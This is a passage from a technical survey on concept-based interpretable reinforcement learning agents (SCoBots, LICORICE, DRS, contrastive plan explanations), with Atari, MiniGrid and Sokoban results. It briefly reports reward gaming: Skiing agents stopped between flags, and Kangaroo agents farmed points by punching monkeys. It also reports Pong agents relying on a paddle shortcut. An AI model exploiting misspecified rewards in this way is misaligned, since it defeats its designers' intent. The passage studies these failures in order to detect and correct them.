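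The relations need no training, so "vertical distance" means exactly what its formula computes. For the third layer, Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network by reinforcement learning and then fit a decision tree that imitates it. The tree decides by comparing one relation at a time with a threshold. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the agent goes right because its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

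They tested SCoBots on nine Atari games. In the "guided" version, a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Ordinary deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
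| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. That is roughly right, although the guided version is clearly worse in Boxing. But the comparison favors SCoBots. They received a nearly perfect list of objects, which a tool called OCAtari reads from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to learn from pixels. The deep agents can also score much higher than they did here. On an older version of the games, the same learning algorithm scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. To discourage overfitting, Delfosse and colleagues used the newer version, which randomly repeats some actions, and they give no SCoBot scores for the older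 one.

The large gain in Skiing comes from the added rewards. People can easily write such rewards in terms of concepts, but they can also get them wrong. The first attempt in Skiing rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The researchers then added a reward for speed. In Kangaroo, agents earned points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor instead of climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo. A reward for getting closer to the baby fixed this, and the guided agent completed the level every time.

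### The shortcut in Pong

The decision tree for Pong depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The unguided SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents both dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as we'd expect for an agent that plays properly.

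To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and its score in the normal game barely changed.

The researchers got the idea from the tree, but it described only the SCoBot. The deep agents were trained separately on different input, so the researchers needed the modified game to show that these agents had a similar weakness. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later found the same flaw in another Pong agent, by training a network with so few connections that its reliance on the opponent was visible. That agent received the ball's coordinates directly, so the shortcut can evidently arise without the ball flickering on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues had suggested as the reason agents prefer the paddle.

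Spotting the shortcut also took human judgement, because following the opponent's paddle is a good way to win the normal game and nothing in the tree marks it as a mistake.

### Starting from pixels

All the SCoBot scores above come from agents that were given the objects instead of having to detect them. The tag policies have a similar advantage, because they receive the robots' positions as numbers. Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect detection by hiding objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to their positions. This noticeably hurt performance only in Kangaroo, but they tested the neural network version, not the decision trees.

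Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built a version that starts from the screen image. It learns to find objects without labels, groups them into types and tracks them from frame to frame. A neural network learns to act on the relations, and an algorithm then turns that network into a set of IF-THEN rules. These are the best scores for each combination, out of four configurations:

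| Action model and source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, objects from game memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Neural network, learned objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, objects from game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, learned objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary deep agent, pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The complete system works in Pong, where it scores 14.4, only 2 points below the ordinary agent. But the other three configurations with rules and learned objects all had negative scores, so this result is as likely to be lucky as typical. In Boxing, errors in finding the objects carried through to the later layers and lowered the score by about 40 points. The researchers dropped Skiing from the full test, mainly because its rewards come late. Their object finder also often mistook trees for the player in that game.

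### Copying a trained policy

Researchers who already have a good agent can use policy distillation to train a bottleneck policy to imitate it. They record the agent's actions in many states and train the new policy to give the same actions. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Policy Distillation* to shrink Atari agents, and the much smaller copies still played at expert level. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) apply it to policies that decide through concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* describes distillation from an opaque policy as the usual way to build a concept-based one.

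A faithful copy shows that the vocabulary is sufficient to predict what the original does. If no copy is faithful, the vocabulary may lack something the original relies on, or the copies may be too simple to combine the concepts properly.

Small disagreements can add up over a game. If a copy agrees with the original on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it will match the original for 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A disagreement may put the copy in a state that the original never visited, where the copy has learned nothing about what to do. In one of Grandien and colleagues' configurations, a Pong network scored 17.0 and the rules extracted from it scored −15.8, on a scale from −21 to 21, so those rules don't explain how the network plays.

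Like Rountree and colleagues' wrapper, even a copy that perfectly matches the original agent's actions may choose them for different reasons. For example, if a Pong agent follows the ball, a copy could imitate it almost perfectly by following the opponent's paddle, because the ball and that paddle are nearly always at the same height. The copy's decision tree would then include only the paddle, and a user would wrongly conclude that the original also follows the paddle. Changing the game so that the ball and paddle are at different heights would expose the error, but more data from normal games would not.

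These doubts disappear if the copy replaces the original, because the user then reads an explanation of the policy that is actually playing. The remaining question is how much worse the copy performs than the original.

### What a missing concept costs

If two states need different actions but have the same concept values, the policy must treat them alike, so it will choose the wrong action in at least one. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a loop, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing for a step it begins in state 2 or 4.

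With the concept "the number is even", the agent can stay when the number is odd and move when it is even. This is the best possible policy, with an average value of 9.5 at a discount factor of 0.9. With the concept "the number is divisible by 3", the agent can recognise state 3 but can't tell 1, 2 and 4 apart. It has to move in all three, although it should stay in state 1, so the average value drops to 9.1.

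The same paper also gives an upper bound on this loss, based on earlier work on merging similar states:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest difference in an action's value, under the best policy, between any two states that the concepts merge. In the example, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an ε of 1.9. The bound is then 2 × 1.9 / 0.01, or 380, although no state is worth more than 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. The bound guarantees that a vocabulary with an ε of zero loses no value, but it is nearly useless for predicting how much value an incomplete vocabulary will lose.

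When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the hard policy without the Orientation and Position concepts, its win rate fell from 83% to 23% in two-against-two games and from 74% to 27% in three-against-three games. Adding a residual to the same reduced vocabulary raised the two-against-two win rate to 51%, though this varied a lot between training runs. But a user can't read or correct the residual, and correcting the soft policy's concepts didn't help the real robots. Someone has to choose a complete vocabulary in advance and label it, which can be expensive.

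### When the action model is hard to read

Knowing all the concept values doesn't tell a user how the policy uses them. The tag policies combine the values with a neural network, and Zabounidis and colleagues accept that their concepts don't make the decision fully transparent.

Although trees and rules are readable in principle, Grandien and colleagues admit that their rule sets are hard to interpret because they contain many rules with long lists of conditions. Rules that recommend different actions can also apply to the same state. A majority vote then decides, so a user who finds a rule that fits the situation can't be sure that it determined the action.

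A readable action model also needs a richer vocabulary than a neural network does. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and kept only the properties of individual objects, the neural network versions did significantly worse in one of nine games, while the decision trees did worse in six. A tree that tests one number at a time needs many extra branches to approximate the distance between two objects, which a network can compute from their coordinates, so someone has to supply "distance" to the tree as a concept.

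## Which concepts should such a policy have, and who labels them?

Researchers usually choose the concepts themselves, and outside simple games a person or another model has to label the states. Recent methods need far fewer labels, and one of them can choose the concepts automatically. But it chooses the concepts the agent needs, which may not be the ones a user would ask about.

### Why labels cost more than in classification

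A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by acting, and the data changes as the agent improves. People therefore can't label everything once at the start, as they can for a bird classifier that learns from a fixed set of photographs. For example, an untrained DoorKey agent wanders near its starting point and seldom unlocks the door. If people label only the states it visits at this stage, the concept predictor trains on hardly any examples of open doors, and it will be unreliable once the agent learns to get through them.

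Successive states are also nearly alike. One step in DoorKey might turn the agent or move it by one cell, while the key and the door stay where they are. Labeling a hundred consecutive states may therefore improve the predictor little more than labeling ten.

Joint training, described in the previous section, avoids both problems by using a label for every state the agent visits. When Ye and colleagues trained policies this way, they used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task, where one label gives the values of all the concepts in one state. They used 4 million labels for DoorKey, which would take a person about 11,000 hours at ten seconds per state.

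### Spending a small budget well

LICORICE, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues propose, needs only 300 labels for DoorKey, or 50 minutes of work at the same speed. It spends them in two rounds of 150, and each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps each state with a probability of 10% until it has 1,500 candidates. Skipping most states makes the remaining ones less alike.
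2. The algorithm trains five separate concept models on the labels so far and requests labels for the 20 candidates on which they disagree most. It repeats this until it has spent the round's labels.
3. It trains the policy's concept predictor on all the labels collected so far.
4. It freezes the concept predictor and trains the action model by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy then collects the candidates for the next round.

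For concepts with a fixed set of values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of models that give the most common answer. If three of the five models predict that the door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For graded concepts, the algorithm uses the variance of the predictions. Neither measure can detect a mistake that all five models share.

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on DoorKey, PixelCartPole, DynamicObstacles, and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. In PixelCartPole the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in DynamicObstacles it has to reach a square while avoiding moving balls. The table gives rewards as percentages of the reward a policy gets when it receives the true concept values. The simpler methods use the same labeling budget either all at the start or at random times.

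| Task | Labels | Reward, LICORICE | Wrong concept values | Reward, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 100% | (graded concepts) | 36% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 89% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 96% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 98% |

The part of the algorithm that matters most depends on the task. Using only a single round lowered the reward in PixelCartPole to 53%, presumably because a poor policy never visits the states that a good one does. In DoorKey, keeping every state instead of one in ten lowered the reward to 78%.

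The Pong result shows that an agent can play well while reporting inaccurate concepts, so high reward doesn't show that its explanations are right. With only 1,000 labels, the policy earned 99% of the possible reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may be small, since a Pong concept can take hundreds of values and only the exact one counts as correct.

Ye and colleagues describe the labels in these experiments as perfect human annotation, but they came from the games' code or memory. The experiments therefore don't show how well LICORICE works when annotators get tired or interpret a concept differently from one another. People would also have to fill in every concept for each chosen state, so DoorKey's 300 labels would require 3,600 values. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a method that requests the value of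 one concept in one example at a time, but for models that score outputs rather than act.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, might replace the person who labels the concepts. Ye and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with the same budgets. The policies earned 83% of the possible reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but at most 22% in the other three tasks. In DoorKey, GPT-4o misjudged whether the door was open 38% of the time, even though the prompt explained what an open door looks like. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In PixelCartPole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well, but not their speeds, which require comparing several frames.

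A concept predictor also learns its labeller's mistakes. In DoorKey, GPT-4o got 30% of the concept values wrong, and the predictor trained on its labels got 31% wrong. Collecting more labels from the same source wouldn't fix its consistent errors.

Newer models are probably much better at this. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to label recorded camera images for a robot that does kitchen tasks such as heating bread and brewing coffee. A language model proposed the yes-or-no concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", and people reviewed them. A decision tree then learned to choose the robot's next skill from the predicted concepts. The tree learned from expert choices rather than rewards, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the labelling problem is similar. On average, the tree got 85% to 95% of the way through three of the tasks before its first wrong choice,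 and 37% of the way through making coffee.

Wen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's answers with scores from CLIP, an older model that rates how well a caption fits an image. The poorer labels lowered performance in every task and made the trees much larger, so the explanations were longer and less accurate.

The labeller can also limit the vocabulary. Each concept had to be visible in a single image, which ruled out "the bread has already been heated". The tree got only 36% of the way through the bread task. When the researchers also gave it the concept values from the previous step, it got 85% of the way through.

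*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to predict a vision-language model's labels as a side task, without having to base its actions on them. This protects the agent from bad labels, but the policy can act for reasons that its concepts don't cover.

### Choosing concepts by what they separate

LICORICE assumes that someone has already chosen the concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* introduces Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm for choosing them. DRS aims to choose concepts so that states with the same concept values share the same best action.

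Here is an invented example from a version of DoorKey with doors of different colours:

| State | Key on the floor | Door open | Door yellow | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | Fetch the key |
| 2 | no | no | yes | Unlock the door |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | Walk through |
| 4 | no | no | no | Unlock the door |

Without "door yellow", states 2 and 4 look the same to the policy, which is harmless because the agent should unlock the door in both. Without "door open", states 2 and 3 look the same, and the agent will either walk into a closed door or try to unlock an open one. Without "key on the floor", states 1 and 2 look the same, and they also need different actions. A vocabulary of two concepts should therefore leave out "door yellow".

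The formal version compares the values of actions, not just which action is best. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that a trained agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The difference between two states is

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The ε in the previous section's bound on lost value, 2ε / (1 − γ)², is the largest such difference between any two merged states. The bound holds if the trained agent's policy is optimal.

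The bound can be very large even when merging states loses no reward. Suppose the agent reaches the goal on its fifth action from state 2 and on its eighth from state 4. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, these states are worth 0.99⁴ and 0.99⁷, or about 0.961 and 0.932. Merging them loses no reward, since the same action is best in both, but ε is at least 0.0285 and the bound is at least 570, even though no state is worth more than 1.

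DRS starts with an ordinary trained agent, estimates Q, and records many of the states the agent visits. It then looks for a set of at most k concepts that minimises the sum of D over all the pairs of states it merges. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the agent acts differently. This search took under ten minutes in the experiments, whereas training a policy for every possible set would be infeasible.

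The paper proves that a stricter version of DRS finds the set of k concepts with the smallest possible ε. The stricter version may separate a pair of states only if it also separates every pair with a larger difference. The researchers dropped this rule because it was too restrictive and worsened results in CartPole, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

DRS saves people from having to choose concepts, but not from having to label them. To compare sets of concepts, it requires the value of every candidate in the recorded states, including the candidates it will reject. The researchers recorded 200,000 steps per task, and Pong had 228 candidates. A person would struggle to label that much data, though a program that reads the game's memory can do it easily.

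### How well the selected concepts work

The researchers made the candidate concepts by splitting numbers at thresholds, as in "the ball's horizontal speed is below −1". Each method kept a quarter of them. The researchers compared DRS with random selection and with two simple rules, one for choosing concepts that are true about half the time and one for choosing concepts that best account for differences in Q. The table shows DRS's lead in reward over the best alternative, first with true concept values, then with imperfect predictions after a simulated user corrected half of the concepts.

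| Task | True concept values | Half of the concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid (DoorKey's concepts) | 28% | 87% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pong | behind | 4% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

In Glucose, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent's concepts are thresholds on six numbers, including the patient's blood glucose and its recent trend. The researchers call this a real-world healthcare environment, but no real patients took part. The 44% is also hard to interpret because it depends on which reward the researchers counted as zero when they rescaled. They chose −20, based on how the policies had performed.

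Policies with DRS's concepts have the highest reward after corrections, but they also had the highest reward before them, so the results don't show that corrections help these policies more than other policies. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts improved the DRS policy by only 7%, and correcting three quarters improved it by 30%. In the other three games, the researchers cut training short so that there would be enough errors to correct.

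Researchers who classify birds usually keep 112 of the 312 concepts in a standard dataset, and DRS selected the same 112. But so did the rule that prefers concepts that are true about half the time, so this result is only weak evidence that looking at decisions helps.

### Concepts without labels

A network could also learn its own concepts, so training would need no labels. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Escaping Local Views* for teams of agents that each see only part of the map, mostly in combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent's network has 16 "slots", each containing a probability that its concept is present and a list of 16 numbers. The agent estimates the value of each action using only these slots and a summary of the whole team's slots.

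Instead of using labels, the method trains the network to reconstruct the agent's own observation from its slots, reconstruct the full game state from the team's slots, and predict the next slots from the current ones. Agents also receive a bonus for reaching situations where that prediction is poor, which encourages exploration. The method did at least as well as the alternatives in most scenarios, and its agents won over 90% of games in one of the hardest.

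Sun and colleagues name the slots afterwards. They divide an observation into 11 parts, such as "enemy 1", "teammate 2" and "last action", and measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part. Then they give every part its own slot, choosing the assignment with the greatest total effect. In the model they examined, they named slot 2 "enemy unit 1 tracking" and slot 11 "self-state", and left five slots unnamed.

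This procedure would assign 11 names to any network, even an untrained one, so the names alone are little evidence that they are right. Following slot 2 through one game gives better evidence. Its activation fell as enemy 1 moved away, recovered when the enemy came back, and dropped sharply when the enemy died. This is what we'd expect if the slot's name were right, though it is only one slot of one agent in one game.

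The researchers also forced slots on or off and played ten games with each setting. The team won all ten games when unmodified. With slot 9 ("enemy unit 3 tracking"), it won none when the slot was forced off and three when it was forced on. With slot 6 ("teammate 2 monitoring"), it won nine in each setting. The agents therefore use some of the slots. These results don't confirm the slots' names, because the researchers counted wins and didn't check whether agents without slot 9 stopped reacting to enemy 3 in particular. They also tested only the 11 named slots, so the agents may depend just as much on the five unnamed ones.

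Even if all the names are right, they only name parts of the input. A StarCraft player would explain a fight with words such as "retreat" or "focus fire" (everyone attacking the same enemy), but no slot has such a name. The 16 numbers in a slot can also encode much more than its name suggests. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "cooperation concepts", which are meant to be closer to a player's vocabulary but are also represented as lists of numbers.

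### Concepts for control and concepts for users

A vocabulary chosen for control can leave out what a user wants to know. In MiniGrid, DRS kept 11 of the 44 candidate concepts. It kept three of the four about the direction the agent was facing, but on average none of the ten about which column the key or the door was in. A user who asks why the agent went left may well expect to hear that the key was on the left, but this policy has no concept for the key's column.

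Selecting concepts based on decisions can also favor a vocabulary that reflects a bad habit. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the height of either one separates nearly the same states. In ordinary games, DRS would have little basis for selecting the ball's height over the paddle's, though most people would want the agent to rely on the ball.

A concept can keep its name while its meaning changes during training. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) used language models to define relations such as "left of" in short programs, which takes much less work than labelling states. The agent then adjusted each definition to earn more reward, with a penalty for departing from the original. In Skiing, the learned regions for "left" and "right" stretched diagonally above each flag, because a skier has to start turning early. A penalty that is too strong prevents the agent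 from adapting the concept to the game, while one that is too weak can let it swap "left" and "right".

One compromise would be to reserve part of the vocabulary for concepts that users ask about and use DRS to choose the rest. The reserved concepts would need labels, and the policy might ignore some of them. But a user could find out which ones it ignores by changing their values, and this can be useful to know, for example if the agent ignores the colour of the door.

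## How can concept classifiers explain why one plan was chosen over another?

Concept classifiers can explain what is wrong with an alternative plan. A user proposes the alternative, called a foil, software tests it in the agent's own model of the task, and the classifiers help find a concept that explains why it fails or has a higher cost than the agent's plan. Sreedharan and colleagues, who developed this method, found the right concept in every case they tested. But these explanations are about the task and would be the same whatever the agent's policy network computed.

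### Why not walk through the skull?

On the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down from a high platform, get past a skull on the lowest floor and reach a key. Suppose the agent plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. Costs act as negative rewards, so the agent prefers plans with a low total cost. A user who doesn't know the rules might ask why the agent doesn't just walk left through the skull or attack it. The real game has no attack action, but Sreedharan and colleagues add one for the example.

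The agent may represent the game as pixels or as the contents of the console's memory, so it has no word for "skull". But it does have some way of predicting what an action will do, such as a simulator or a learned neural network. Running the foils there shows that walking left kills the character and that attacking costs more than the whole plan. The user still needs the reasons, which the method gives in this form:

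- Moving left requires that there is no skull on the left, and there is one.
- Attacking when there is a skull on the left costs at least 500.

"No skull on the left" is a precondition of moving left, meaning it must hold for the action to work. The 500 is an abstract cost, which is the lowest cost the action can have in any state where the named concept holds.

Sreedharan and colleagues explain only the first failing action in the foil, and name one missing precondition even if there are several, because social scientists have found that good explanations are selective. If the foil runs to the end without reaching the goal, the method adds a final action that works only in goal states and explains why that action fails. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it.

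### The definitions in symbols

Let T(s, a) be the state that the agent's model predicts after action a in state s, or ⊥ if it predicts failure. Let C(s) be the set of the user's concepts that are true in s according to the classifiers. A symbolic model is a set of rules about these concepts that gives each action's preconditions, effects and cost.

The rules only have to be right near the plan and the foil. They form a local symbolic approximation of the agent's model if, for every action a and every state s in some chosen region,

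a(C(s)) = C(T(s, a)) and cost(C(s), a) = cost(s, a)

On the left of the first equation, we describe the state in the user's concepts and then apply the rules. On the right, we simulate the action with the agent's model and then describe the result. Both sides must give the same description, and the rules must also give the right cost.

A concept c explains why action a failed in state s if c is a precondition of a and c is not in C(s). The abstract cost of an action, given concepts c₁ to cₖ, is

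cost_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = min cost(s, a), over all states s where c₁ to cₖ are true

To explain why the foil (the alternative plan) is worse than the chosen plan, the method selects concepts that are true at each of the foil's steps, so that the abstract costs of those steps add up to more than the cost of the chosen plan.

Restricting the region an explanation covers can make it much simpler. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, point out that a character with a sword can walk into the skull safely, so the full precondition is "no skull on the left, or has a sword". The player can't get a sword on the first screen, so the rule for that screen is just "no skull on the left". A user who applies this shorter rule to later screens will sometimes be wrong, and the rule doesn't state that it covers only the first screen.

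Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a local symbolic approximation always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. But the proof gives every state its own concept, so it doesn't show that words people know will be enough.

### How the search finds a missing precondition

The search starts with all the concepts that are false in the state where the foil failed. It then samples other states where the same action works and eliminates any concept that is false in one of them, because a concept can't be a precondition of an action that works when the concept is false.

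Here is an invented run for the skull, with three concepts that are all false where the character fails:

| State | No skull on the left | Holding the key | On the top platform | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil fails, next to the skull | false | false | false | all three |
| Moving left works, top platform | true | false | true | no skull, top platform |
| Moving left works, lowest floor | true | false | false | no skull |

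The character can move left on the top platform without the key, so holding the key isn't a precondition. It can also move left on the lowest floor when the skull is further away, so being on the top platform isn't one either, and "no skull on the left" is the only remaining candidate.

The samples come from random walks that start at states along the plan or foil, so the result is local to the area around those states. The search stops when it has used up its sampling budget. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, add that if the vocabulary is certain to be complete, the search can stop as soon as one candidate remains, because the cause of the failure must be among the candidates.

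If the user's vocabulary had no concept for the skull, the search would have eliminated everything by the third row. An empty list means the vocabulary can't explain the failure, and the system can then prompt the user for more words.

The list can also become empty when the user has supplied all the right words. Suppose the character can have a sword. With the sword, it can move left when the skull is there, which removes "no skull on the left" from the list. Elsewhere, it can move left without the sword, which removes "has a sword". The actual precondition is that at least one of the two is true. Sreedharan and colleagues solve this by adding combinations such as "no skull on the left or has a sword" to the vocabulary as single concepts. A program can generate these without asking the user, but 20 concepts already give 190 pairs, and the explanations get harder to read.

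### How the search explains a higher cost

When a foil works but costs too much, the search looks for concepts that raise the cost of the foil's steps. One version of Sokoban used by Sreedharan and colleagues has a switch that the player turns on by walking over it. Pushing the box costs 1 when the switch is on and 10 when it is off. Suppose the agent's plan detours over the switch and needs six moves and three pushes, for a total cost of 9. The user's foil skips the switch and needs only two moves and three pushes, but it costs 2 + 30 = 32.

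To find out why, the search samples states where the agent can push the box:

| Sampled state | Switch off | Wall on the left | Cost of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 10 |
| 2 | yes | no | 10 |
| 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 1 |

The lowest cost of a push is 10 when the switch is off and 1 when there is a wall on the left. The search chooses "switch off" for each push in the foil because it gives the higher minimum cost. With two moves costing at least 1 each and three pushes costing at least 10 each, the foil costs at least 32, compared with 9 for the chosen plan. The user can be told that pushing a box while the switch is off costs at least 10.

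The search first allows one concept per step and permits more only if that fails. Suppose instead that a push cost 10 only when the switch was off and a wall was on the left. Each concept by itself would then guarantee a cost of at least 1, so the lower bound on the foil's total cost would be 5, less than the plan's 9. The search would then try pairs and find the right one. This procedure is greedy, and Sreedharan and colleagues say that it doesn't always find the shortest explanation.

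Sampling can also make the bound too high, because the search may miss a rare state where the action has a low cost. The agent's model gives the foil's actual cost directly, so this error affects the reason given to the user but not the conclusion that the foil costs more.

### How sure is the explanation?

A concept may survive the precondition search just because it is nearly always true, so Sreedharan and colleagues calculate the probability that each surviving concept is a precondition.

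Suppose the classifiers make no mistakes, and that before sampling a concept is as likely to be a precondition as not. Let q be the share of all states in which it is true. If it is a precondition, it will be true in every state where the action works. If it is irrelevant, it will be true in each of those states with probability q. After n samples in which it was always true, Bayes' rule gives

P(precondition) = ½ / (½ + ½qⁿ) = 1 / (1 + qⁿ)

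| Share of states where the concept is true | After 5 samples | After 100 samples | After 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 99.95% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

A concept that is true in half of all states would probably be false in at least one of five samples if it were irrelevant, so finding it true in all five is strong evidence that it is relevant. The same result is almost no evidence for a concept that is true in 99% of states, because it would probably be true in all five samples anyway.

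This is why Sreedharan and colleagues' lowest reported confidence, for a foil in Montezuma's Revenge, was only 0.511 even though the answer was right. Their original concepts for the game, such as being on the rope, were true in between 0.05% and 20.6% of sampled states. The preconditions were mostly negations, such as not being on the rope, and these are true nearly all the time. (Their appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three foils on that screen, which is impossible if the lowest was 0.511, but both figures are close to a coin flip.)

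In that case the search had eliminated every other concept after about 100 samples. If we knew that the vocabulary contained the missing precondition, it would have to be the last remaining concept, and 0.511 would be far too low. If we didn't know this, we would have more reason to worry, because an irrelevant concept that is true in 99.95% of states has a 78% chance of surviving 500 samples. But the calculation leaves out the fact that the concept was false when the action failed. This would be very unlikely for an irrelevant concept that is almost always true, so the low figures are probably too pessimistic.

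#### What classifier errors do

The basic search permanently removes a concept after a single contrary observation, so even a very accurate classifier can cause it to discard the correct precondition. If a classifier misses a concept in 0.28% of the states where it is true, the correct precondition has about a 25% chance of remaining after 500 samples. Sreedharan and colleagues found that some of their less accurate classifiers caused the search to discard the correct precondition and return an empty list.

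Their final version lowers a concept's probability after a contrary observation and drops the concept only when the probability falls below 0.01. If a concept is true in half of all states and its classifier is right 99% of the time, its probability of being a precondition is again about 0.97 after five samples in which the classifier reports it as true. One contrary report lowers this to 0.38, so a single mistake no longer eliminates a true precondition. A second contrary report lowers it to 0.012, just above the cutoff.

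### Seven searches with known answers

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on two screens of Montezuma's Revenge and on modified versions of Sokoban. The Sokoban versions included the switch game with different costs, one where pushing fails when the switch is off, and one where pushing from a pink cell costs 10.

| Game | Foil | Concept found |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Walk right instead of jumping right | Not on the rope |
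| Montezuma's Revenge | Walk off a ledge instead of using the ladder | Not on the left ledge |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Walk left instead of jumping over the skull | No skull on the left |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Move down instead of waiting | Clear of the crab below |
| Sokoban, switch required | Push without turning on the switch | Switch on |
| Sokoban, switch lowers the cost | Push without turning on the switch | Switch on |
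| Sokoban, pink cells | Push from a pink cell | On a pink cell |

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote ten concepts for each screen. For Sokoban, they used concepts that students had suggested, keeping 18 for the switch games and 32 for the one with pink cells. They then doubled each vocabulary by adding the negation of every concept. The classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average in Montezuma's Revenge, and 99.46% and 99.34% accurate in the two Sokoban games.

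The search found the correct concept every time, using up to 500 samples in Montezuma's Revenge and 750 in Sokoban. Its average confidence was above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs and 0.86 for the crab.

These results show that the search works when the right concept is in the vocabulary and has a good classifier. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose the foils and wrote the concepts, making sure they covered the reasons for the failures. The Sokoban results are more convincing because the students who supplied the words didn't know the method. But the researchers chose those foils too, and real users might ask about much longer or stranger plans. Removing the right concept from the vocabulary would be a harder test, since the search should then return an empty list instead of a common but irrelevant concept.

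The experiments also treated the concepts as statistically independent, but Sreedharan and colleagues found that many of the students' concepts overlapped or even meant the same thing. If the skull is the only enemy on a screen, for example, "no skull on the left" and "no enemy on the left" are always either both true or both false, so no amount of sampling from that screen can distinguish them. Either is correct there, but they lead to different expectations about the next screen.

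A more accurate assumption, used in the confidence calculation, is that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as in all states. In the Sokoban game with the switch, the two frequencies differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The similar assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 11 points.

All the games were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. For games with random outcomes, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running the foil many times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome. Randomness could also mislead the precondition search. In the Atari version that Delfosse and colleagues used for their bottleneck policies, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A character told to walk left into the skull might jump over it instead, and the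 search would count this as evidence that moving left doesn't require the skull to be absent.

### The explanation is about the task, not the policy

The method's biggest limitation is that it doesn't show what the policy network computes. It explains the task's constraints and costs according to the agent's model. In these tests, the researchers made both the Sokoban plans and the foils by playing the game themselves, without using a trained agent, and the method could explain them just as well.

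Some Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If a user asks why such an agent moved up instead of staying still, the method might answer that staying still would let the ball past. This is true and a good reason to move up, but it applies equally to an agent that watches the ball. The user would not learn that the agent follows the paddle, and might well conclude that it tracks the ball.

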